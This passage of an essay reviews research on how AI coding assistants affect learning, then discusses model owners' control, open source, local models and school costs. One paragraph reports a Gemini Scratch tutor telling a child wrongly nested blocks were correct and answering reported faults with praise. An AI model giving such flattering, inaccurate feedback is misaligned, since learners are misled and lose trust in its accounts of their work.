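The experiment took about an hour, and none of the participants needed Trio for a job. Shen and Tamkin did not test a coding agent, but they expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because the user of an agent does even less. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in an Anthropic program. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so this result does not obviously benefit the company.

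### Math practice in Turkey

A much larger trial in school mathematics found a similar loss. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, concluded that pupils used a plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practiced, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

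The classes practiced in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others had a plain tutor, a chat window that ran on GPT-4. The rest had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer.

| Practiced with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
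| Plain tutor | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

With the plain tutor, practice scores rose by almost half, but exam scores were 17 percent lower than those of pupils who had no AI. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not change exam scores. These figures are adjusted for differences such as the pupils' earlier grades. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both tutors were very successful.

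The plain tutor gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time, so it might have taught pupils its mistakes. But their exam results were not much worse on the kinds of problem where its reasoning usually failed. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main problem was that pupils asked for solutions. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" But the trial can't fully separate the two explanations, because the guarded tutor withheld answers and also had better information.

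### Beginners with a code generator

An older experiment with young programmers found no such harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. None had programmed in a text-based language, though most had used Scratch or something like it. Over three weeks, the learners attended ten 90-minute online sessions and worked through up to 45 small tasks. About half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned descriptions into code. After each task, all the learners had to change the finished program without Codex.

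| Test | Learned with Codex | Learned without |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code during the course, with Codex available to the first group | 80% | 44% |
| Changing code during the course | 66% | 58% |
| Writing code one day after the course | 61% | 63% |
| Changing code one day after | 60% | 59% |
| Writing code a week later | 59% | 50% |
| Changing code a week later | 48% | 35% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Codex could solve 41 of the 45 tasks from their descriptions alone, so that difference is weak evidence of the learners' own ability. The later tests are better evidence because nobody had Codex for them, and the learners who had used it earlier did no worse than those who hadn't.

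The tasks in which learners changed code by hand may explain why. In about half the tasks where learners used Codex, they submitted its code unchanged. But they then had to change that same program themselves, which is hard to do without working out what it does. Human instructors also commented on incorrect work. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had neither these follow-up tasks nor comments from instructors.

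Codex helped stronger learners more than weaker ones. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had tested everyone on Scratch at the start. Among the better half, those who had used Codex scored 86 percent a week later on writing code, against 63 percent for those who had not. Among the weaker half, the scores were 34 percent with Codex and 36 percent without. These groups had only 16 to 18 members each, and 21 of the original 90 learners had dropped out. Still, the result makes sense, because a child who doesn't know what a loop is can see that the code works but not how Python writes a loop.

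*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 learners. On average, learners who had AI during the course scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, which is close to zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47). The result depended heavily on whether learners could use AI in the exam. Those who could scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, while those who couldn't scored 0.06 lower (interval −0.36 to 0.24).

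The 0.76 figure measures what people can do with AI help, which is useful to employers but doesn't answer Kay's question. The 0.06 figure is more relevant to his question. It rules out a large average benefit and a very large average harm, but not a moderate harm. Seven of the ten studies lasted less than ten weeks, and most of the learners were university students. All the studies were published between 2023 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about today's coding agents.

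### Talking to a tutor in Scratch

Research with younger children has mostly looked at what they make and how they talk to the AI. *ChatScratch* (2024) had 24 children aged 6 to 12 make projects both in ordinary Scratch and in a version with AI help. It examined whether the AI supported creative work, good code and projects that meant something to the child, but not whether the child could program better the following week. *A vibe coding learning design to enhance EFL students' talking* (2025) followed two students who made apps for learning English, and looked at their requests, their conversation and whether the apps worked.

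In the German study *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) worked with 23 children aged 9 to 13 who had just had their first six Scratch lessons. Each child wore a headset and spoke with Google's Gemini, which could see the Scratch window and had instructions to help without revealing the solution. The first task was to make a cat walk in a square, pausing after each side, and finish where it started. The next was to steer a starfish with the arrow keys. In about 45 minutes, 19 children reached the starfish task, and only one went beyond it.

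The tutor never gave a complete solution in a single reply. But it missed the error in 61.5 percent of the 603 replies where the child's program had one to discuss. It told one child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't. Another child complained to someone in the room that the tutor responded with praise when told about a fault. The children had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong, yet nine of the 23 said afterward that they trusted its answers to always be correct.

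Before the lessons, one of the researchers tried the tutor on 24 typical mistakes, and it missed an error in only 15.7 percent of the relevant replies. The researcher began each conversation by describing what was wrong, in a quiet room with a good microphone. The children's typical remark was six words long, and their most common one was "yes." The tutor may therefore work badly for a child who can't describe a fault, despite its results with the researcher.

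About 91 percent of the children's remarks to the tutor about their work were replies to something it had just said. The tutor mostly asked questions and the children answered them, whereas Papert had wanted children to program the computer. Twelve of the children's 1,216 remarks asked for the whole solution, and none asked about a general idea in programming, such as what a loop is.

The study had no comparison group and did not test learning. The model was also a preview from December 2025, and newer ones may read a screen better. Jacobs and colleagues mention an earlier assistant, Scratch Copilot, which 18 children aged 7 to 12 used by typing their questions. Ten of them wished it could see their screens. The German children's assistant could see their screens but still overlooked most of their mistakes.

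### When being stuck is useful

Researchers have suggested ways that AI help could reduce or increase learning. The best supported is that it reduces learning because learners skip debugging. Kay thought that children learn when a program does something they didn't expect, as Beth did when her ship flew off in the wrong direction. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI met fewer such surprises and then did worst on the questions about errors. The study did not assign people to meet more or fewer errors, so it is likely but not proved that meeting fewer errors caused the poor scores.

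False confidence is another danger, because learners who think they have understood something stop working on it. The Turkish pupils who used the plain tutor didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Older learners can be more realistic. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers said they had been "lazy" and still had gaps in their understanding. *A Guiding Framework for K-12 Teachers in Creating AI-powered Learning Technologies* (2026) cites a college engineering course in which students felt more productive with AI but no more confident that their code was correct.

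Spending less time stuck can also help. Kazemitabaar's learners took an average of 210 seconds to write a program with Codex and 361 without it. As a result, 23 of the 33 learners with Codex completed the last topic, lists of values, compared with 9 of the 36 without it. The learners with Codex were also keener to go on programming, which matters because a child who gives up can't learn from later errors.

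How much people learn while programming with AI depends largely on which errors it removes. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, programmers without AI lost time on Python's rules for formatting text, which had nothing to do with Trio, so everyone in the main study got hints about those rules. Beth learned a great deal from making gravity pull in the wrong direction, whereas a missing bracket would have delayed her without teaching her anything about gravity. An assistant that fixed the bracket and left the direction for her to correct would suit her well, but it would need some indication of what she was trying to learn.

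AI may also let people attempt more ambitious projects, and so meet ideas they would otherwise have missed. *Code for All* (2026) describes a vibe coding competition whose entries included an app for checking the health of plants and several for learning languages. Most participants made something that worked, although high quality still depended on human expertise. AI could help with the problem Kay found at PARC, where adults knew Smalltalk but couldn't design a card file. Each of them could have had a working card file in minutes and started changing it. It is unclear whether they would then have learned the 17 ideas inside it, and the competition's results concern the apps more than what their makers learned.

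### Hints, questions and withheld answers

If learners lose something when the AI does the work, designers can make the AI do less of it. The guarded tutor in Turkey, for example, prevented the harm but produced no gain over books and notes.

In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without hints, but they did not learn significantly more than those with human hints.

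Jacobs and colleagues cite a study by Greifenstein and colleagues in which 36 children aged 7 to 12 tried to repair six faulty Scratch programs. The children succeeded most often when a hint told them where the fault was and how to fix it. For the cat's square, such a hint might point to the turning block and suggest another angle. But a hint that leads to more repairs doesn't necessarily teach more, since giving the child the corrected program would lead to the most repairs.

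Two trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in schools. They give some idea of whether learners will use a tutor that makes them think, though neither tested programming by pupils.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 math classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their math lessons. Pupils worked in pairs, and the teacher planned each lesson, introduced it and led a discussion afterward. About three-quarters of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions, and 2 percent gave solutions. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google has an interest in the outcome, but it registered its plan in advance and an outside company ran the tests. Pupils who were already good at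 math gained the most.

*One Click Away* (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach pupils rather than answer for them, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Pupils used it alongside Khan Academy's online exercises. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research found for the exercises without AI. According to Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors*, pupils largely ignored the tutor, asked it about other things or tried to talk it into giving the answers. The economist Philip Oreopoulos, who worked on the trial, told Chalkbeat that the tool was ready for a keen student but that "most students don't use it that way."

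The two trials differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results differ, but the larger gain came where teachers built their lessons around the tutor. In Tennessee, pupils could ignore it and mostly did. Designing a tutor to withhold answers also does little to stop a child from getting them from another chatbot on her phone.

For programming, having learners change the code by hand looks more promising than having the AI refuse to write it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also suggest having learners solve a short puzzle before using generated code, such as putting its shuffled lines in order, though they did not test this. Beth could do this with the five lines that pull her ship toward the sun. She would have to notice that the program must have the distance before it can divide by it. That is a small part of understanding the rule, but more than she would learn from pressing a button.

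### Has code become a detail?

The experiments may be testing knowledge that nobody will need. Few programmers read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and their work doesn't suffer. If coding agents can write Python as dependably as compilers write machine instructions, programmers need to know the details of Trio no more than they need to know the layout of a chip. Learners could spend their time on larger ideas, such as how to organize a program or what it should do. This is compatible with Kay's view of literacy, since he expected better languages to replace the programming languages of his day.

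*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software engineers, who reported learning less about programming languages and libraries when they worked with AI. Their attention had moved to designing the overall structure of software and directing agents. The paper calls it "unclear what learning is being done" beyond getting better at working with the AI. The engineers also reported that they broke problems into parts less, and nobody knows yet whether people who direct agents need that skill.

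A language model is only partly like a compiler. A compiler translates the rules the programmer wrote, but a language model also has to choose rules that the request leaves out, such as how the sun's pull changes with distance. Beth can leave the syntax to the model and still be the author of the game. But if she leaves it all the choices and never finds out what they were, she has learned how to ask for a game, not how the game works.

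In Kazemitabaar's study, the learners who benefited from Codex had done well on a test of Scratch, which has no brackets or spelling to get wrong. Their knowledge of loops, conditions and variables seems to have been useful even when a machine wrote the code, while knowing syntax may matter less. The evidence is thin, because those learners may also have been quicker in general, but it fits the trial in Sierra Leone, where AI also helped most those who already knew more. Weaker learners who use AI as a way of "moving to higher-level ideas" may end up understanding neither those ideas nor the lower-level ones.

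### What a test of Kay's claim would measure

Kay claimed that children who build and repair their own models over several years become better thinkers. To test whether this holds for AI-assisted programming, researchers would have to follow children for years as they worked on projects of their own choosing. They would need at least three groups: one that programs by hand, one that builds programs with AI, and one that spends the time with equally enthusiastic teachers on something else. Without the last group, researchers could mistake the effect of good teaching for an effect of programming, as they could in the Logo studies.

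The first thing to measure is whether children understand what they have made, which can be tested without code. Suppose a ship in Beth's game circles the sun at a distance of 100 units and a speed of 10. The tester asks whether a ship at 200 units would have to go faster or slower to stay in a circle. A ship stays in a circle when the square of its speed, divided by its distance, equals the sun's pull.

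| Rule in the game | Pull at 200 units | Speed needed at 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square, as in real gravity | 0.25 | About 7 |
| Beth's rule in the 1972 story | 2 | 20 |

The right answer is "slower" under one rule and "faster" under the other, so a child who doesn't know which rule her game uses can only guess. If she knows the rule, she can work out the answer, or at least make a prediction and test it.

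Next, the tester could ask for changes, as Goldberg did at Jordan Middle School. Each child should make some changes with AI and some without it, because both abilities matter and, as Maier and colleagues found, the results can be very different. To test whether children check a program against real data, the tester could give them a table of the planets' distances from the sun and the lengths of their years, and see whether they use it to decide which of two games has the right gravity.

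The hardest part of Kay's claim is about how children think away from the computer. A test might ask them to work through a dispute about a fishing quota without a computer. Children who had learned what Kay hoped for would look for the assumption on which the two sides disagree. The test should take place months after the lessons, and the markers should not know which group each child was in.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose one group scored 0.2 standard deviations higher than another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 400 children in each group, even if they could assign each child separately. In practice they would assign whole classes, and classmates tend to resemble one another. With 25 children in a class and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between classes, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1,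 or 3.4, to about 1,360 children, or 55 classes, in each group. The laptop trial in Peru covered 319 schools, so a study of this size is possible, but it would be much larger than any of the programming experiments described here.

The comparison group would also have to avoid using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the task took only about an hour. The AI would also keep changing. During the nine weeks of lessons in Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model that the pupils were using with a newer one. Over three or four years, researchers would have to test a way of teaching, such as always having children predict what a program will do before they run it, while allowing the model to change. If they kept the same model throughout, the results would be of little use to schools.

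## Does AI-assisted programming put control in fewer hands?

AI-assisted programming gives a few companies control over the tools many people now use to make software. It may also leave fewer people able to program without AI, but that is less certain. Fewer Americans are studying computing, but far more people are making programs, and good figures on how many of them could do so without AI are hard to find. Either outcome could occur without the other. A country could have millions of skilled programmers who all rent their models from the same three companies, or very few skilled programmers and a free model on every laptop.

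### Fewer computing students

In autumn 2026, enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 percent at American four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrollment hardly changed, and health subjects grew by 6.2 percent at four-year colleges, so students were choosing other subjects. The Center gives no cause. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists uncertainty about AI in technical fields among the reasons for the year's changes, along with costs and new limits on federal loans to graduate students.

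One small class makes little difference to the number of programmers. If a career lasts 40 years and all earlier classes were the same size, a class 12 percent smaller reduces the total by 0.3 percent. But five such falls in a row would leave new classes at 53 percent of the original size, and the number of programmers would keep falling for decades.

Jobs for beginners matter too, because many programmers learn to judge code in them. In *Vibe Coding*, Anil Dash (2025) wrote that American companies had laid off more than half a million tech workers since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that listings for software engineers had fallen to a five-year low. Dash blames AI and the people who paid for it. These figures can't show that, because they cover experienced staff as well as beginners, and many tech workers who don't program. Interest rates also rose during the period, though Dash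 rejects that explanation.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) looked at young workers separately and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is better evidence, although it covers other exposed jobs besides programming.

Companies could cause a shortage of experienced programmers by each making a sensible decision to stop hiring beginners. Companies have usually given beginners small bugs to fix while experienced colleagues checked their work. An agent can now fix many of those bugs, so a company saves money by hiring no beginners and relying on other companies to train the experienced programmers it will want in ten years. If every company does this, wages for experienced programmers should rise and attract students again. Something similar happened after the dot-com crash of 2000, when American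 computing enrollment fell for several years and later recovered. But employers then still needed people to write the code, so the same recovery may not happen this time.

### Where will open-source developers come from?

Most new programs, including those written by models, use open-source packages, which are ready-made code that anyone may read, copy and change. Volunteers maintain many of them. In the summary line of a November 2026 blog post, Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner who used to be a programmer, asked, "where will the FLOSS developers come from?" FLOSS stands for free, libre and open-source software. The post has the same title as Kay's 1975 article, *Personal Computing*.

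One worry is that AI-assisted programming will leave fewer people maintaining open-source software. Someone could become an open-source developer by using a package, running into a bug, reporting it and eventually fixing one. A person whose model chooses and installs the package may never learn its name. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes research by the economist Miklós Koren and colleagues, who experimented with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended had large increases in downloads, but not in the kinds of engagement that usually keep maintainers going. Koren and colleagues conclude that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption" if developers' income depends entirely on direct engagement from users. That condition doesn't apply to every maintainer, since some are paid by an employer and others never expected any income.

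*Someone else's code* reports that maintainers also face a huge influx of proposed changes written with AI, most of them not very good and some from people who can't understand what they are submitting. If a model writes a change in five minutes and a maintainer needs half an hour to check it, ten people can create five hours of work for the maintainer in less than an hour of their combined time. A maintainer who responds by refusing all outside changes also turns away beginners, including whoever would have become the next maintainer.

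Some have done so, according to *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026). The scheduling company Cal.com went further and closed its source code in April. The makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, talked about hiding their tests because an agent could use the tests to rebuild the product from outside, but their founder later said this was mostly a joke. Bleasel is less worried than these examples suggest, because anyone could always copy open-source code. The code's value also came from people's trust in code they can read, the community around it, and maintainers who had spent years on a problem. Bleasel also says AI is speeding up maintainers' work.

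A smaller group of experienced maintainers may be able to look after the same packages. That would keep the software working but leave it dependent on fewer people.

### More people are making software

*Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that submissions to the store doubled in 2026. *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) repeats a statement from Apple's developer conference that the store was receiving over 1,000 apps an hour, which would be almost 9 million a year. That figure probably includes updates to existing apps. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*, using data from the research firm Sensor Tower, puts the lowest recent year at about 420,000, or 48 an hour, and even several doublings of that rate would not reach 1,000.

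Downloads have not kept pace, and Mehrotra reports that users are tired of sorting through low-effort apps. But downloads are a poor measure of personal software, because an app that someone makes for their own phone needs only one user and may never appear in the app store.

In *AI and amateurism*, Doctorow describes a journalist who vibe coded an alert that gives the tail number of every plane that flies over his house. Doctorow has no use for such an alert but is delighted that somebody does. He is alarmed by vibe-coded software in products that millions of people use, but he thinks letting people build what they need works better than any amount of asking them about it. In *Itch scratching*, Doctorow (2026) adds one main worry, that unskilled makers can't judge whether their own app exposes their private information.

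The writer and programmer Paul Ford thinks skill itself could spread. In the New York Times, as quoted by FlowingData, he says he could teach someone to make a complex web app in a few weeks, and that in about six months a learner could do much of what took him 20 years to learn. If he is right, more people will know how to get good software made. But the experiments on AI and learning give some reason to expect that they may still be unable to repair it without a model.

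Many people want neither skill. Matthew Yglesias wrote in an April 2026 tweet that he would rather buy software than make it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Karpf, who would rather pay too much for his MacBook, similarly thinks in *You Can't Make Me Vibecode* that Linux, the free operating system, failed to become dominant because it "demanded a relationship to software that most people didn't want to have".

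Their preference weakens the complaint that AI is taking programming away from ordinary people, since most of them never programmed or asked to. People who never make software can also benefit when it becomes easy to make, because a customer who could replace a program has more power over the company that sells it. 虎嗅网's *AI编程的悲剧，并不只在于它杀死了软件* (2026), an article on a Chinese business website, describes an uproar in Silicon Valley after someone used AI to reverse-engineer Adobe software and turned it into an open-source program. Whether or not that was legal, it shows how much weaker a company's hold on its customers can become.

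### What the owner of a hosted model can decide

A hosted model runs on its owner's computers. The user sends a request over the internet and gets back text or code. The owner can therefore change the terms at any time, much as the company behind a web-based game can change the game's rules. Unlike a game, though, a hosted model is a tool people use to make other products.

| What the owner decides | What it could mean for a child making Spacewar |
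|---|---|
| Price | Her family may stop paying in the middle of a project |
| Minimum age | She may not be allowed an account |
| Permitted uses | The model may refuse to write part of her game |
| Which model answers | The same request may get a worse result after a change |
| Withdrawal | A model she has learned to work with may disappear |
| Logging | The company may keep her requests and code, and anything private in them |

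Owners have used several of these powers. In 2025 OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and Anthropic's set 18, so a nine-year-old like Beth couldn't have had her own account with either. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it was shutting off Codex, the model Kazemitabaar's young learners had used, though it then kept access open for researchers.

Companies have also kept strong models from most people. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model was unusually good at hacking and those organizations could use it to secure their software first. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company put a model of the same class on general sale in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In October, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked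 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first while only selected users could try it.

Restricting a model that is good at breaking into computers is easy to defend, because everyone is safer if the owners of important software can fix it before criminals get the same help. But the company that makes the model decides whose software is important enough for early access. A large firm with access can check its code with the strongest model available, while a volunteer who maintains a package the firm depends on may have to wait.

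Apple can affect whether software written by a hosted model reaches an iPhone, though it can't change what the model writes. According to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026), Apple had blocked updates to Anything since December before removing it in March, and the app was back in the store by April 3. Apple reportedly wanted Replit and Vibecode to make changes such as removing the ability to make apps for Apple devices, according to *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*. When Replit's update finally appeared in May, neither Apple nor Replit explained what had changed, AppleInsider reported.

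These disputes limited what people could do inside an app, though people could still open many of the same tools in a web browser. But because a private settlement doesn't reveal what Apple will allow, another company planning such an app may decide not to build it.

Apple also restricts people who only want to make an app for themselves. The Chinese article summarizes an Atlantic essay by the game designer Ian Bogost, who made more than a dozen small programs with AI in a year. One was a timer for his watch, which could only buzz once because Apple reserves continuous vibration for its own notifications. Keeping apps on his devices also involved a $99 annual developer fee. Bogost had hoped AI would break the hold of a "priesthood" over computing, but he concluded that the priesthood was still there. Meiklejohn, who made the restaurant app for his hotel stays, can keep a test version on his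 phone for up to 90 days. He wants Apple to simply let people keep their personal apps.

### Dash's argument

Dash, who has helped build several companies that let people create things with code, subtitled his essay *Empowering and Imprisoning* and means both words seriously. He no longer programs regularly, so his knowledge of tools goes out of date. He compares himself to an electrician who understands the wiring but suddenly has to do all the work in French. A model handles the unfamiliar details, which lets him finish projects on nights and weekends. He also thinks models are well suited to small scripts that run once and never connect to the internet.

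Dash's case against vibe coding begins with pay. He writes that programmers had become expensive and powerful, and that some used their power to push their employers to behave better. In his account, investors then put billions into tools that would make programmers cheaper. He offers no documents to show this motive, and investors would have had reason to fund a tool that companies want to buy even if programmers had never challenged their employers. The effect on programmers' bargaining power could be the same either way. Dash accepts that companies could use the same tools to help their staff produce more instead of replacing them.

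Dash then argues that nobody can make anything truly radical by vibe coding, because models learn from existing code. This is the weakest part of the essay. By late 2026 models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they can learn from past work without being limited to repeating it. His own example, the World Wide Web, also weakens his argument. He says it was mostly plain text in existing formats, and that its originality lay in an insight about people. Someone with an insight like that could ask a model to write the ordinary parts.

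He has a better point about new tools. If programmers learn what to use from their models, a language that the models weren't trained on may be hard to introduce. Smalltalk programmers already had to build special connections before agents could work in their systems, and the packages that Koren's models recommended gained downloads. A few companies may therefore influence which languages and packages programmers use, without intending to or refusing anyone anything.

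Dash also asks whether the big AI companies would let their models build something that threatened those companies. OpenAI's terms in 2025 forbade using its models' output to develop competing models. Dash doesn't name an ordinary app that a company refused to generate for this reason, and a company would often have trouble recognizing a threat. In 1990, a request to write the first web browser would have looked like a request for a document viewer. But some threats are easy to recognize, such as the advertising filter that Kay expected Dynabook owners to write. A company that sells both advertising and a hosted model would have a reason to refuse that request and the means to refuse it.

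### Keeping the code and changing suppliers

Once a hosted model has written Beth's game, she can save the code and play without the model. In *AI Is Quietly Changing Who Gets to Build Software*, Marc Watkins (2026) describes several programs that university teachers made this way. One is John Boyer's Homer Reader, which shows the Greek text of the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* beside several translations. It has no AI in it, so it would still show the text if every AI company closed.

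Watkins made an activity in which students compare an AI-generated organ with real anatomical images. Later he decided they would learn more by labeling the organ themselves. If he had bought the activity from an educational software company, he couldn't have changed it, but he could change his own in a few sessions with a $20-a-month plan from OpenAI or Anthropic. He describes this as taking control from the software companies. He no longer depends on them, but he still relies on an AI company for changes he can't make by hand.

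He can choose which one, however. The web code that one model writes is ordinary text that any other model can read, whereas a HyperCard stack was of little use without HyperCard. Watkins used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to make a single activity about housing costs. If one of these companies doubles its price, he can take his files to another and continue. Competition helps less when all the suppliers have the same reason to impose a rule, as they might with age limits, and it doesn't reduce Apple's control of the iPhone.

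Many personal programs also need somebody else's data. Meiklejohn's restaurant app needs reviews from one service and delivery listings from another, and either service could change its pages or shut him out. Some services may choose to make this easier. Doctorow describes Wreccer, a system the novelist Naomi Novik is helping to build for sharing recommendations among small groups of people with similar taste. Its makers are designing it so that users can vibe code their own screens and bring in information from elsewhere.

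### Running a model locally

An open-weight model is a language model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, because its maker has released the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The maker can't withdraw a downloaded copy, raise its price or read what people type into it. Doctorow complains that the industry treats such models as "side-shows and toys and demos", but he expects people to keep making software with them long after what he calls the AI bubble has burst.

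In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best hosted ones. Few people can run the best open-weight models at home, because the computer has to hold all the parameters in fast memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. People often compress parameters to four bits each, which loses some accuracy.

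| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | A computer that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A good desktop with 24 GB of fast memory |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | A workstation with 96 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Several specialized processors in a server |

The spare memory holds the conversation and the code the model is working on. A school is likely to choose something like the second row, so its model will be further behind than the best open-weight ones are. That matters little for a common kind of program, such as a small Spacewar, but it would matter more for an app with nine linked tables, like the Bucharest teacher's.

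Speed is the other limit. The computer has to read all 15 GB of a simple 30-billion-parameter model for every token it writes. If its memory delivers 450 GB a second, it can write at most 30 tokens a second. A game of 300 lines might take 3,600 tokens, or two minutes. If 30 children asked for a game at once and the computer answered them one at a time, the last child would wait an hour. In practice the wait would be much shorter, because the computer can work on several requests each time it reads the parameters, and many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token.

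A school that owns a copy of a model still usually can't see the training data or afford to train a successor, so it depends on some company to release the next one. The permanence of open-weight copies is also a risk, because the maker can't recall them if the model turns out to be very good at helping criminals.

### A class of 30

A $20-a-month plan for each of 30 children costs $7,200 a year, or $240 per child. Adjusted for inflation, that is about a third of what American schools spent on each child's books when Kay wrote his 1972 paper. If the class programs for an hour a week over 36 weeks, the plan costs $6.67 per child for each hour of use.

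For a local model, suppose the school computer draws 500 watts for six hours a day, 180 days a year, electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a staff member spends two hours a week maintaining the computer at $50 an hour. In both cases, the children already have laptops.

| Cost over three years | Hosted plans | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $21,600 | $0 |
| Electricity for the model | $0 | $243 |
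| Staff time | $0 | $10,800 |
| Computer for the model | $0 | The purchase price |

The local model is cheaper if the computer costs less than about $10,560. If the school pays for plans only nine months of the year, that limit drops to about $5,160. Staff time is the largest known cost, so a school where a teacher volunteers to do the work would reach a different answer from one that has to hire somebody. Other classes could use the same computer at other times, which would also favor the local model. But an AI company might offer schools a discount, and the hosted model would probably write better programs.

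The school also has more control if it runs the model on its own computer. It can keep the children's requests in the building and use the same model for as long as the hardware lasts. With hosted plans, it has to accept the supplier's age limits and logging, and a price that could change before the next school year.

Neither arrangement meets Kay's demand that a personal computer be "owned by its user" and work in the woods. The local model belongs to the school, and a child who takes her laptop home can't reach it unless the school lets her connect from outside. She has something close to the portable terminal that Kay rejected in 1972 as fine for inverting large matrices but no good for animation. His objection is weaker here, because running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and Beth's animation runs on her own laptop. In the woods she could play her game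 and change any rule she knew how to find, but she couldn't ask the model to change one for her.

To do that, Beth would need a model on the laptop itself. One with 8 billion parameters would fit and would work without a connection. But it would make more mistakes than the school's model, so she would have to read its code more often.
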